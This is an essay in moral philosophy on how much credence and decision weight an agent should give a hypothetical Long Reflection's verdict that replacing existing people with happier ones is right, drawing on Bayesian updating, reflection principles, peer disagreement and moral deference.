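# How much weight to give a Long Reflection's verdict when it conflicts with present moral views

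## What is a Long Reflection, and how could its verdict conflict with present values?

A Long Reflection is a long period of collective moral inquiry that some philosophers want humanity to go through before it makes irreversible choices about its future, such as whether to settle other star systems. People would try to work out what is ultimately of value, and would put off anything that might fix the answer in advance. The idea belongs to longtermism, the view in moral philosophy that the value of what people do today depends mainly on its effects in the very distant future. Most writing on the subject is about whether humanity should hold such a period, and how. A different question is how much weight a thoughtful person alive today should give the reflection's moral conclusion, its verdict, if she finds it badly wrong.

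The philosopher William MacAskill coined the term "Long Reflection". In Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, he imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating moral questions for 10,000 years. That September, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), he spoke of perhaps a million years. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, written for an Oxford research centre, suggested "perhaps tens of thousands of years". Toby Ord's guess in *The Precipice* (2020) was lower, at centuries or more. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, reproduces the passage, in which Ord allows longer for projects like settling other galaxies and compares the period to the Renaissance, since ordinary life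 and most kinds of progress would continue. In *What We Owe the Future*, which MacAskill was releasing when the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2022) interviewed him in August, he treats the Long Reflection as an ideal to approximate, not as something he expects to happen.

These figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but this matters less than it seems to, because they are judgements about how much time humanity could spare rather than estimates of how long moral inquiry takes. MacAskill reasons by proportion. A person gives some thought to her values before choosing a career, and a civilisation that may last billions of years can do the same on its own scale. Ten thousand years is the same fraction of a billion-year future as about seven hours is of an eighty-year life. Ord adds that the expansion of the universe gives no great reason to hurry. Galaxies move out of reach every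 year, but in *The Precipice* he judges the relative loss to be slow.

The time is meant to protect against lock-in, an outcome that nobody can later reverse. MacAskill's argument starts from past moral errors. Aristotle was clever and morally serious, and defended slavery. Kant ranked the races by moral worth and thought women had no place in civil society. Most people in most periods have confidently held some view that their descendants found abominable, so it would be surprising if the present generation were the first exception. Such an error does limited damage while later generations can still correct it, but the damage may be permanent if humanity builds the error into institutions it cannot change or carries it to other stars. 80,000 Hours introduced another of its interviews with MacAskill by warning that a bad practice may last forever if people do not end it now. Greaves and her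 co-authors also argue from ordinary decision theory that someone who faces an irreversible choice, and will soon learn something relevant to it, has reason to wait.

In a passage in *What is existential security*, Ord places the reflection second of three phases. Humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction and keeps it low, then reflects, and then sets about achieving its potential. The EA Forum wiki entry *Long reflection* records that critics, including Robin Hanson, doubt that anyone could reach such safety without making irreversible decisions on the way. For Ord, the final aim is to work out which future is best, but before each irreversible act people need confidence only in the broad shape of what they are aiming at. MacAskill would not commit participants to a particular moral method, only to things that look good on almost any view, such as more knowledge, more empathy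 and more time. He also allows that they may never settle some questions, in which case the verdict could be a compromise, with one part of civilisation devoted to art and human flourishing and other parts to pure bliss.

The potential for conflict with present values is therefore part of the reason for holding a Long Reflection. If people expected it to confirm what they already think, they would have little reason to hold it. Greaves and colleagues raise the possibility of a "Theory X", a correct moral theory radically unlike any yet proposed, and a reflection that found it might contradict everyone's present views. The argument from past error gives reason to expect that some present values are mistaken, but it does not identify which ones or establish that a given departure from them is a correction.

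### The replacement case

For example, an agent might be 90% confident that it is wrong to replace existing people with happier new ones, where replacement means painlessly killing people without their consent so that others who would enjoy life more can exist in their place. The Long Reflection might then conclude that replacement is right.

The conclusion is repugnant, but a recognisable line of moral thought leads to it. On the total view, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it, and one can raise that sum by adding people as well as by improving existing lives. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 billion people each have 50 units of lifetime well-being still to come, and that 10 billion newcomers would each have 80. Replacement raises the total from 500 billion units to 800 billion. Someone who accepts the total view, and who also thinks that one should always bring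 about the best outcome by whatever means, has to count that as a reason to go ahead, and a decisive one if nothing else is at stake. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that philosophers underrate the arguments for classical utilitarianism, which includes the total view, but his credence in consequentialism was only about one half and he opposed violating rights in its name.

The agent in the example thinks that existing people have a claim on their own lives, and that the happiness of people who would otherwise never have existed cannot outweigh it. She gives her remaining 10% credence to the total view or something near it.

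### What counts as a verdict

"The reflection concludes that replacement is right" can describe three quite different situations, and writers often slide between them.

In one case, the reflection has taken place and delivered its verdict. The agent can look at how the participants ran it, which arguments persuaded them, and who disagreed. The verdict is then evidence of a familiar kind, like the findings of expert panels and courts, though reached over a far longer period, perhaps 10,000 years.

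More often the reflection has not happened and the agent is predicting it. She may think it 70% likely (again an illustrative figure) that a Long Reflection would endorse replacement. Having to predict the verdict adds a doubt, because she can be wrong about what the reflection would conclude as well as about whether it would reach that conclusion for good reasons. Her present views also shape her prediction. If total utilitarians predict a total utilitarian verdict and their opponents predict the opposite, we mostly learn what each side already believes.

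Another kind of verdict is that of an idealised self, meaning what a particular agent would value if she had more information, more time and fewer biases. This is hypothetical, so nobody needs to run the process. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill gives the example of a man who robs a shop every morning and spends the money on heroin. A friend who wanted to do him a favour would ask what the man would want himself to want, rather than buy him heroin. But the friend then has to work out what the idealised man is like, which MacAskill points out takes some philosophy. A friend who thinks that only experiences matter will picture the idealised man wanting the best possible experiences, while the man himself may think he would also want knowledge for its own sake.

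An idealised self is also one person, whereas a Long Reflection is a collective undertaking. The agent's idealised values could include a firm objection to replacement even if most of the participants in a Long Reflection came to favour it. (Whether different people and procedures would end in agreement is a large question in its own right.)

### What the verdict might be about

How a verdict can help the agent depends partly on what morality is. Metaethics studies what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and what would make them true. A few metaethical positions come up often.

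Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral claims are correct, even when one knows all the relevant facts about the world. It is not itself a metaethical position. One can describe it by giving each claim a moral credence, a degree of confidence from 0 to 1. MacAskill complains that philosophers often ignore moral uncertainty and behave like football fans, choosing a favourite theory and then acting as if it were certain.

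Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think of them. In MacAskill's preferred version, goodness and badness are found in conscious experience itself, so a person learns that pain is bad by being in pain. If realism is true, a Long Reflection is an attempt to discover which moral claims are true, and its verdict can be wrong.

Moral anti-realists deny that such independent truths exist, but they agree on little else. Some think moral truths depend on people's attitudes, and others reject moral truth altogether.

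Idealising subjectivism belongs to that family. On this view, something is valuable for an agent because she would value it after idealised reflection, whereas a realist could treat the verdict of that reflection only as evidence of value. Two agents with different idealised values could each be right to reject what the other accepts.

According to expressivism, a person who calls replacement wrong is expressing an attitude against it, not reporting a fact about it. MacAskill, who uses the broader term non-cognitivism, compares saying "murder is wrong" to saying "yuk" about murder.

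Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but hold that there are no moral facts. They conclude that every claim that something is right, wrong, good or bad is false, including both "replacement is wrong" and "replacement is morally required".

A person can also be unsure which of these views is correct. In the same interview, MacAskill put about half his credence in error theory and divided the rest among realism, subjectivism and non-cognitivism, with realism getting the largest share.

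### Credence and decision weight

Suppose the verdict does move the agent's credence. It still does not follow that her actions should move with it, or by the same amount. The decision weight of a view is how much it counts in choosing an act, and it can be far from the credence the view receives. MacAskill's example is someone who is 90% confident that nothing is right or wrong, and who wonders whether to give money to an effective charity. On the 90% view it makes no difference what he does. On the other 10% it matters a good deal, so the small credence decides the question. (MacAskill admits that this argument is harder to make formally rigorous than it looks.)

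The standard way of combining credence and stakes is expected value. Let *p* be the agent's credence that replacement is right, *G* the moral gain from replacing if it is right, and *L* the moral loss from replacing if it is wrong. Leave aside the possibility that it is neither. Then the expected moral value of replacing, compared with leaving people alone, is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

and replacing comes out ahead only if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*/*G*. At the agent's starting credence of 0.1, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss.

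By this rule, an agent may be required to act against the moral view she thinks more likely, as some illustrative numbers show. If *p* = 0.1, *L* = 100 and *G* = 2,000, the sum is 200 − 90 = +110, so she ought to replace even though she is 90% sure that replacement is wrong. If the verdict then raises *p* to 0.7, but *G* is only 10 and *L* is still 100, the sum is 7 − 30 = −23, so she ought to refuse even though she now thinks replacement is probably right.

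The values of *G* and *L* depend on the moral theory used to assign them. A utilitarian counts lost and gained well-being, while a believer in rights counts violations, and there is no agreed exchange rate between the two. Some moral theories only rank acts and give no magnitudes. Huge stakes can also decide the outcome even when the credence is tiny. For example, a one-in-a-million credence that lying is infinitely wrong would rule out a lie that saves a hundred lives, which MacAskill calls crazy. His own rule of thumb is to do as much good as possible without violating anyone's rights, because such violations are extremely serious according to the views that forbid them. Applied to replacement, that rule would favour refusal even at a fairly high credence that the verdict is correct. However, the rule is only as reliable as the judgement of stakes behind it, and a committed total utilitarian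 will say that 300 billion units of well-being are also serious.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Some conflicts between a verdict and present values pose no philosophical problem because they rest on a mistake about the facts. MacAskill describes Aristotle as thinking that slavery was necessary for some people to have good things in life. So far as the defence of slavery rested on that claim about how an economy must work, showing that machines could do the same labour would have undermined it without changing Aristotle's values. The agent might likewise object to replacement only because she expects the newcomers to be miserable within a generation. If the reflection establishes that they would not be, she has reason to change her mind by her own standards.

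Other conflicts expose an inconsistency in the agent's present views. She might believe that one should always produce the greatest total well-being, that replacement would produce it, and that replacement is wrong. These beliefs cannot all be true, but she could give up the principle about total well-being instead of accepting replacement. MacAskill's example shows how much such a choice can matter. A woman who has counted her friends and family a hundred times as heavily as strangers decides that everyone should count equally. She can lower her family to the strangers' level, or she can raise strangers to her family's level, as though she had a special bond with every person alive. Both positions are consistent, but she may find far more at stake in a stranger's suffering under the second. So an agent who learns that her views conflict has to revise at least one of them, but which she keeps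 may depend on what she cares about most.

The remaining conflicts, which are about basic values, are the hard ones. The agent accepts the reflection's forecasts and agrees that total well-being would rise, but she holds no principle that commits her to maximising it. She still thinks that the claim of existing people outweighs the happiness of possible ones. The participants in the reflection, who know everything she knows and more, disagree. A realist can say that one side is making a moral mistake, but nobody can correct her by pointing to a fact about the world that she has got wrong or a contradiction in her views.

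She will not always know which sort of conflict she is in. If the verdict comes with its arguments, she can use them to check her own view for factual mistakes and contradictions. She can't do that if she is told only that replacement is right. A prediction of the verdict may also come without arguments, since one can forecast a conclusion without being able to forecast the reasons for it. The hard version of the replacement case therefore assumes that she has made those checks and still disagrees.

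## How far should a conflicting verdict change one's moral credence?

In the hard version of the replacement case, the agent learns only that the reflection concluded the opposite of what she thinks. We assume for now that there are moral facts, since without them it is less clear what a reliable reflection would be reliable about. The verdict is then evidence about her question, roughly as a medical test result is evidence about whether a patient is ill. How much it should change her credence depends on how often a reflection would reach this conclusion if the conclusion were false.

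### Updating on the verdict

The standard rule for such updates is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the credence in it divided by the credence in its negation, so a credence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. When evidence comes in, one multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

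new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

Let *V* be the agent's present view that replacement is wrong, and let *C* be the event that the reflection contradicts it. As before, assume that replacement is either right or wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent starts with a credence of 0.9 in *V* and gives *C* a probability of 0.1 if *V* is true and 0.8 if *V* is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.8, or 1/8, so if *C* occurs, her odds on *V* fall from 9 to 9/8, and her credence in *V* falls to 9/17, about 0.53.

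A verdict that she trusts a good deal has therefore moved her from near conviction to about even odds, though she still slightly favours her original view. Because she began at nine to one, the evidence would have to favour replacement by more than nine to one to change which view she favours. Someone who started at 0.99 would still be at about 0.93 after the same verdict.

If the reflection caught every moral mistake, raising the 0.8 to 1, the agent's credence in *V* would drop only a little further, to 0.47. If instead it contradicted true views 2% of the time rather than 10%, her credence would drop to 0.18. So a defender of the Long Reflection who wants to move a confident opponent does better to show that it seldom condemns correct views than that it catches nearly all errors.

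### When the reflection may have been distorted

This calculation assumes that the reflection was an honest inquiry with known error rates. The agent may also suspect that the reflection was distorted, meaning that something other than good reasons, such as manipulation, produced its conclusion. Suppose she thinks distortion is 20% likely, and that a distorted reflection would contradict *V* half the time whether or not *V* is true. Suppose also that, before the verdict, she considers distortion independent of whether *V* is true.

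A contradiction can then come about in four ways:

| Possibility | Probability before the verdict, together with *C* | Share once *C* has happened |
|---|---|---|
| *V* true, reflection sound | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072 | 31% |
| *V* true, reflection distorted | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.090 | 38% |
| *V* false, reflection sound | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 | 27% |
| *V* false, reflection distorted | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.010 | 4% |

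The two rows in which *V* is true add up to about 0.69, so her credence in her present view falls from 0.90 to about 0.69 rather than 0.53. The two rows in which the reflection was distorted add up to about 0.42, although she has learned nothing about how the participants ran it.

The contradiction lowers both her credence in her own view and her credence that the reflection was sound, because it had only a 10% chance of happening if both were true. She expected a sound reflection to contradict her with probability 0.17 and a distorted one to do so with probability 0.5, so a contradiction was about three times as likely if the reflection was distorted. Her suspicion of the reflection comes from her confidence in *V*. Had she begun undecided about replacement, at 0.5, the same verdict would have raised her credence in distortion only from 0.20 to 0.22.

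The two questions were independent before the verdict, but the verdict also makes them depend on each other. Her credence in *V* would fall to 0.53 if an inquiry cleared the reflection of distortion, and return to 0.9 if the inquiry found manipulation.

Even a modest chance of distortion limits how far any verdict should change the agent's credence. A reflection that is infallible when sound, but has the same 20% chance of being distorted, contradicts *V* with probability 0.1 if *V* is true and 0.9 if *V* is false. That ratio of one to nine lowers her credence in *V* from 0.9 to 0.5. Longer or cleverer inquiry cannot lower it further unless it also gives her more reason to think that nobody has corrupted the reflection.

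The fall from 0.90 to 0.69 still makes a large difference to the decision rule for replacement. The rule now favors replacing people if the gain if replacement is right is more than about 2.2 times the loss if it is wrong, down from nine times.

### Matching one's future credences

So far the reflection has been like an instrument that somebody else reads. But the agent may also believe that if she lived through it herself, she would come out accepting replacement. There is a well-known principle about forecasts of one's own opinions. In his 1984 paper "Belief and the Will", the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called it Reflection, though it applies to any foreseen change of belief and has no special connection with moral inquiry. As Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states it, for any claim *A* and any number *r*,

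Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*,

where Cr₀ is the agent's credence now and Cr₁ her credence at some later time. If she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain, she should be 70% confident now. If she is unsure what she will think, her credence should equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

If the principle held without qualification and she were sure that the reflection would leave her 99% convinced that replacement is right, she would have to be 99% convinced today.

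David Christensen's 1991 counterexample involves an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If someone knows that she is about to take it and will soon have this confidence, the principle requires her to have it now, which she obviously shouldn't. Van Fraassen (1995) remarks that critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens.

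The drug is a problem for van Fraassen because he had a Dutch book argument that violating the principle is irrational. On this argument, someone who violates it will accept a series of bets, one at a time, that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will take the drug, and a 1% chance that she can fly, whether or not she takes it. Today she will accept 1 cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if she can fly, with the sale void unless she takes the drug. Once she has taken it, she will buy the ticket back for 99 cents, a loss of 98 cents. A side bet on whether she will take the drug, at odds she now thinks fair, means she loses 49 cents in either case.

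Briggs accepts that the bets work but disagrees with van Fraassen about what they show. This Dutch book exposes what Briggs calls self-doubt, the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be defective, while some others expose incoherence, meaning credences that do not fit together. A person can have good evidence for self-doubt, and then it would be a mistake to drop it just to be safe from bookmakers.

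The repair has two parts. An agent should obey the principle without adjustment if she is certain that her future evidence will be true and that she will respond to it as the rules of probability require. Since hardly anyone can be certain of that, Briggs adds a version for everyone else, which the paper calls Distorted Reflection:

Cr₀(*A* | Cr₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*ᵣ.

Here *D*ᵣ is the amount by which the agent expects *r* to be too high, given the evidence she would then have. Briggs gives the example of Persi, a magician so eloquent that if he says a coin landed heads, you will be certain that it did. You are now 90% sure that he knows how it landed. If he reports heads, there is also a 5% chance that he is guessing correctly and a 5% chance that he is guessing wrongly. So you should expect his report to make you certain when the evidence supports a credence of at most 0.95. *D*ᵣ is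 therefore 0.05, and on the supposition that he will convince you of heads, your credence in heads today should be 0.95.

The same calculation gives a very different result for replacement. Suppose the agent expects that a reflection endorsing replacement would leave her 99% convinced, whether or not it was sound. On the figures above, her present credence that replacement is right, given such a verdict, is 0.31. *D*ᵣ is therefore 0.68, so she should now disregard most of her future conviction. She cannot get the size of this discount from the formula alone, because the formula is a consequence of the probability calculus and, as Briggs says, is useful in the way that Bayes's theorem is. She still has to judge how often reflections go wrong.

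A foreseen change in one's own standards is harder to classify than the effect of a drug. Briggs imagines a student who is undecided about God and thinks that a doctorate at William James University, where the professors hold that one may choose what to believe, would make her 90% confident that God exists. If she sees the place as a trap that would ruin her judgement, she should ignore the forecast. If she sees it as an education that would make her sensitive to evidence she now misses, she should adopt the forecast credence now, and if she sees it as some of each, she should move part of the way. A Long Reflection that changed how people weigh the claims of the living against those of the unborn could be read in the same three ways, and someone who predicts that it would persuade her cannot tell from that alone which reading is right. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection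 Principle*, reads van Fraassen's original principle as one about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general, so she must still judge whether the change would be favourable.

Even the qualified principle has a consequence that many people would resist. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small university who thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs, with good reason, within three months. Briggs thinks that if the scientist expects the later evidence to be genuine and not misleading, she should lower her confidence now instead of waiting for that evidence to arrive.

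The agent's position is similar if she merely predicts the verdict. Suppose she thinks it 70% likely that the reflection would endorse replacement, keeps the reliability figures above, and remains 90% sure that replacement is wrong. These opinions are inconsistent. With a credence of 0.9 in *V*, the probability of a contradiction is only 0.236 (the sum of the four rows in the table). For it to reach 0.70, her credence in *V* would have to be about 0.07. She must lower her confidence in *V*, in the forecast, or in the reflection, without waiting for the verdict.

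### Experts and advisors

A Long Reflection is collective, and the agent will not live to see it, so she has to treat its participants as other people. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) applies to other people the same kind of formula that van Fraassen applied to one's future self. To treat someone as an expert on a subject is to adopt her credence, whatever it turns out to be. If you defer to a forecaster and she gives rain a probability of 60%, you give it 60% too. This means deferring both to her information and to the way she reasons from it. But if you have seeded the clouds without her knowledge, you should adopt the credence she would have if somebody told her. Elga uses the term "guru" for a judge whose reasoning you trust completely after correcting for missing information in this way.

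In the hard replacement case, the participants know everything the agent knows, so that correction should make no difference. It might matter in a real reflection, because over ten thousand years the participants could forget things as well as learn them. If none of them had ever feared an early death, for example, the agent would know something relevant that they did not.

Elga thinks there are few people we should treat as experts or gurus. If a weather forecaster is confident of snow, we expect snow, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, we conclude that she is crazy. We stop believing even a very good judge when her claims fall outside a certain range. In ethics, it is hard to know where that range ends. Aristotle might have put the claim that slavery is an abomination well outside it. And if people hold a Long Reflection partly to discover a moral theory unlike any they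 have thought of, they can't decide beforehand to disbelieve whatever sounds too strange.

Most judges are what Elga calls advisors, whose opinions should influence ours without replacing them. On his view, when an advisor disagrees with you, your credence that you are right should equal the credence you would have given it before thinking the issue through, supposing that you would disagree in these circumstances. Suppose you thought beforehand that if you and a friend disagreed in very hot weather, she would be the one who was wrong 80% of the time, because she can't think straight in the heat. If you then disagree on a very hot day, you should be 80% confident that you are right.

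For the agent, the circumstances include how long the reflection lasted, whether anyone could silence dissent, how many participants rejected the verdict, and how closely the participants agree with her on related questions. Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion, and also about whether human beings have souls and whether rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of this, so even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she does not expect Beth to be right about it. Elga thinks that if Ann tried to set aside her reasoning about all these issues, there would be no fact left about how reliable she considers Beth.

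He extends this to changes in a single person, saying that the earlier and later selves may inevitably distrust each other after a religious conversion or a scientific revolution. So the agent should give substantial weight to a reflection that shared most of her moral outlook and departed from it only over replacement, and less weight to one that had abandoned her outlook entirely. This approach is plausible when applied to a friend with strange politics, but it is harder to accept here, because the more thoroughly mistaken present values are, the less weight the agent would give to a reflection that corrected them.

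### May the present view count against the judge?

In the distortion calculation, the agent's confidence that replacement is wrong raised her credence that the reflection had been distorted. This can look like cheating, as if she had argued that the reflection must have been distorted because its verdict conflicts with her view.

Some philosophers defend that inference, at least in favourable cases. They follow G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics about the external world by saying that he was more certain he had hands than he was of any premise in their arguments. A Moorean agent reasons that because replacement is wrong and the reflection concluded otherwise, the reflection must have gone wrong somewhere.

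Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle he calls Independence, which forbids this. Under Independence, one should not rely on the reasoning behind one's own belief about a claim when judging how much weight someone else's belief about it deserves. Without some such rule, a non-expert who disagreed with a whole profession could dismiss its view by reasoning that she is right and the professionals are therefore wrong.

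The best cases for the Mooreans involve very high confidence. In one of Christensen's cases, two friends are splitting a restaurant bill. One works out her share on paper, checks it, repeats the sum several ways on a calculator, and gets $43 every time. The other, who seems to have been just as careful, says it is $45. Most people feel that the first friend may keep her answer and suspect that something odd is going on with the second. Ernest Sosa calls such cases Moore-like, since only the second friend's answer seems to count against her, and Jennifer Lackey concludes that Independence is false.

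Christensen agrees that she may keep her answer, but says she needn't use the sum to justify it. Two people who check that carefully almost never disagree, so when they do, one of them is probably joking, lying or badly confused. She can rule out most of these possibilities for herself but not for her friend. She could have reasoned like this before seeing the bill, and the reasoning would be the same whatever her answer had been.

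The agent's figures can pass the same test, depending on where her 0.9 comes from. Suppose she sets aside her view of replacement and estimates that moral judgements she has reached with this much care are right nine times in ten. She can then start undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and treat her own judgement as evidence that multiplies the odds by nine. As long as her mistakes and the reflection's are independent, the verdict takes her credence that replacement is wrong to 0.69 and her credence in distortion to 0.42, as before. She has relied on facts about her reliability, without assuming that she is right about replacement. But if 0.9 only measures how strongly it seems to her that replacement is wrong, she has begged the question. Given how many confident moral judgements of the past were wrong, she might rate the reliability of her own at 0.7. The same verdict would then leave her credence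 that replacement is wrong at 0.36 and her credence in distortion at 0.29.

She also lacks the advantage that the friend with the calculator has. She can be sure that she isn't drunk or joking, but she can't tell as easily whether a bad upbringing or a self-serving motive has distorted her view. She is one of the people replacement would kill, so she has an interest in its being wrong. If it would have killed the participants too, they reached their verdict against their own interest, which counts in their favour.

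The more of an agent's views the reflection contradicts, the less she trusts it. Suppose it contradicts five of her moral views on largely unrelated questions, each held at 0.9, with the other figures unchanged. The probability that it would contradict all five is about one in 7,000 if it is sound and one in 32 if it is distorted. Her credence in distortion therefore rises to about 0.98, and her credence in each of the five views returns to about 0.89.

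Elga calls something close to this absurd. If two friends judge a long series of horse races without ever learning which horses won, neither can find out that she is the better judge by noting how often they disagree and assuming that the other made most of the mistakes. Christensen allows a version of it when you have good reason to trust your own source before comparing it with the other. In his example, almost all almanacs are accurate, a few are worthless, and you have excellent reason to believe that yours is accurate. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on 17 facts in a row, you should conclude that the stranger has a bad one. My five-view calculation needs a similar reason to trust the agent's own moral outlook, but it simply assumes one, because it allows that the reflection might be worthless and never that her outlook might be. If she allows both, she can conclude from a long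 run of disagreement that one of them is badly wrong, but not which.

Independence also has drawbacks. Thomas Kelly imagines two equally good judges who consider the same evidence, which in fact supports a credence of 0.2. One arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, and when they learn of the disagreement, both move to 0.5. Kelly objects that this treats the good reasoner and the bad one alike and ignores the evidence they started with. Christensen replies that the bad reasoner still has a reason to revise that the good one lacks, because he misread the evidence. The disagreement gave the good reasoner misleading evidence, and taking it seriously is not a fault. So the agent may be right about replacement, for good reasons, and still be rational to lose confidence in it.

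Someone who disputes enough of your beliefs may also leave you with no independent grounds for judging his reliability. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who thinks nearly everyone is deluded. If you had to revise your beliefs whenever you lacked independent grounds for thinking yourself the better judge, you would have to revise them in response to him. Christensen therefore suggests revising your beliefs only to the extent that you have independent grounds for trusting the other person's judgement. You have no such grounds for trusting the man in the hat, but you might have some for trusting a Long Reflection if its participants had more information and argued openly. Whether these advantages make moral judgement more reliable is an empirical question.

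The details remain unsettled. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents further counterexamples and ends with a revised principle, and Christensen concedes in *Formulating Independence* (2020) that a precise statement is hard to find. Elga argues in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007) that a general policy of giving ground to people who disagree offers incoherent advice when the disagreement is about that policy. He would give ground on many matters, but not on how to respond to disagreement. A Long Reflection could raise this problem by concluding that nobody should defer to Long Reflections.

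### Moral deference

Some philosophers would say that weighing judges in this way misses something about morality. We accept a doctor's opinion about a rash or an engineer's about a bridge without understanding the reasons, but there seems to be something wrong with an adult who thinks an act permissible only because a reliable person told her so. This is deference, and deferring on whether killing several billion people is permissible would be an extreme case of it.

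Alison Hills is the best-known critic of moral deference. Her *Moral Testimony* (2013) discusses possible objections to trusting other people's moral testimony, including that it may damage one's character and that one should try to gain and use moral understanding instead. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* summarises her account of moral understanding as a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. A person who has only the conclusion may do the right thing this time, but cannot explain it or work out what to do in a slightly different case. Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's description of a virtuous person as her own moral compass. An agent who accepted replacement on the reflection's word would instead be relying on someone else's moral judgment.

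If this is right, it is an objection to forming moral beliefs from testimony, but it doesn't show that the verdict is poor evidence. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) makes this point against Hills. It grants that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but denies that anyone understands more by ignoring reliable testimony. Ignoring the verdict doesn't help an agent understand why replacement is right, if it is, and it leaves her credence at 0.9 when she has reason to lower it to 0.69.

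David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*. He argues that, other things being equal, people have a moral duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. Deferring to a moral expert who is more likely than you to be right reduces that risk, so deference can be admirable and even required. Someone who insists on working everything out for herself improves her own understanding while other people bear the risk of her mistakes. I think this is a strong reply when the stakes are high, since the people she might wrong have little reason to care how well she understood what she was doing.

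But Enoch's argument supports refusing replacement in this case. The agent's credence in *V* is 0.69, so, leaving aside differences in the stakes, she runs less risk of wrongdoing by refusing. The duty would support replacement only if she trusted the reflection enough for its verdict to bring her credence in *V* below one half. For example, her credence would be about 0.17 if the reflection contradicted true views only 2% of the time and false ones 90% of the time, with no chance of distortion.

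Our suspicion of moral deference may also be a poor guide to a case like this. Sarah McGrath has pointed out that this suspicion is puzzling if moral realism is true, since ethics then has facts to be expert about, as other subjects do. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains it as a special case of our suspicion of deferring to people who are no better placed than we are. If that explanation is correct, the suspicion should fade for a judge who really was better placed, and the agent's reluctance to defer would rest on ordinary doubts about whether the Long Reflection was better placed.

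If the participants gave her their reasons, she might not have to make that choice. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes transmitting a moral conclusion, which gives the listener second-hand knowledge, from propagating it, which leads the listener to know it first-hand. Arguments developed over ten thousand years might be too long for anyone to follow in a lifetime, but she could accept any parts she understood without deferring to anyone. If she is only predicting the verdict, however, she has none of the participants' arguments, so the weight she gives it depends on how reliable she thinks they would be.

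## How reliable is moral reflection?

The calculations about replacement used made-up error rates, such as a 10% chance that a sound reflection would contradict a true moral view. Nobody has measured such rates, since nobody has held a Long Reflection and there is no list of correct moral answers to check its verdict against. Some indirect evidence comes from how societies have revised their moral views over many centuries, and from psychology studies of what happens when people think about a moral problem for a minute or two.

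### The record of past mistakes

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that liberal Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines this as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which much of society is responsible. He writes for moral realists. He thinks people can do terrible things while sincerely believing them right, as he supposes some crusaders, inquisitors and Nazis did.

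One of Williams's arguments, which MacAskill also makes, is that because past societies made serious moral errors, ours probably does too. Williams adds that societies have made such errors while feeling proud of their progress. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, while they crucified people and owned slaves. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and his generation's parents did not.

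His other argument does not rely on history. Suppose that on each of 15 independent questions, such as abortion, prisons, world poverty and the treatment of animals, someone is 95% confident that her society is not making a catastrophic mistake. Her confidence that it has avoided all 15 mistakes should be 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. Avoiding one mistake may also mean making the opposite one. If a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, Americans have tolerated about a million murders a year. But if neither fetuses nor animals matter morally, about a million women a year take on life-changing burdens because their culture has wrongly taught them that they should.

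The 46% depends on how the possible mistakes are related. If no two of them could occur together, the 15 chances of 5% would add up to 75%, leaving only 25% confidence that society had avoided them all. Williams thinks many mistakes do exclude each other, since a society cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But if all 15 would follow from a single error about whose interests count, and none could happen without it, the confidence would be 95%.

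Like the argument from history, this one does not show which views are mistaken. On Williams's figures, a person should be 95% sure of each of her views while expecting at least one to be wrong. His argument therefore gives the agent little reason to doubt any one view she has examined with care, such as her view of replacement.

History supports trust in a Long Reflection only if later people corrected earlier people's moral mistakes by some means that would go on working. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that the record shows this. People today got their values from the same history they are judging, so it is no surprise that it seems to them to have moved in the right direction. A Roman looking back on the end of human sacrifice would have had the same impression.

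The trend may also have been an accident. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Or liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, or because countries that trade with each other have reasons to conform. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect further moral improvement under different conditions.

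Whether there has been steady progress depends on the moral view used to judge it. On the total view, which leads to replacement, the record is mixed. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, so on that view smaller families have arguably prevented an enormous amount of well-being. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms.

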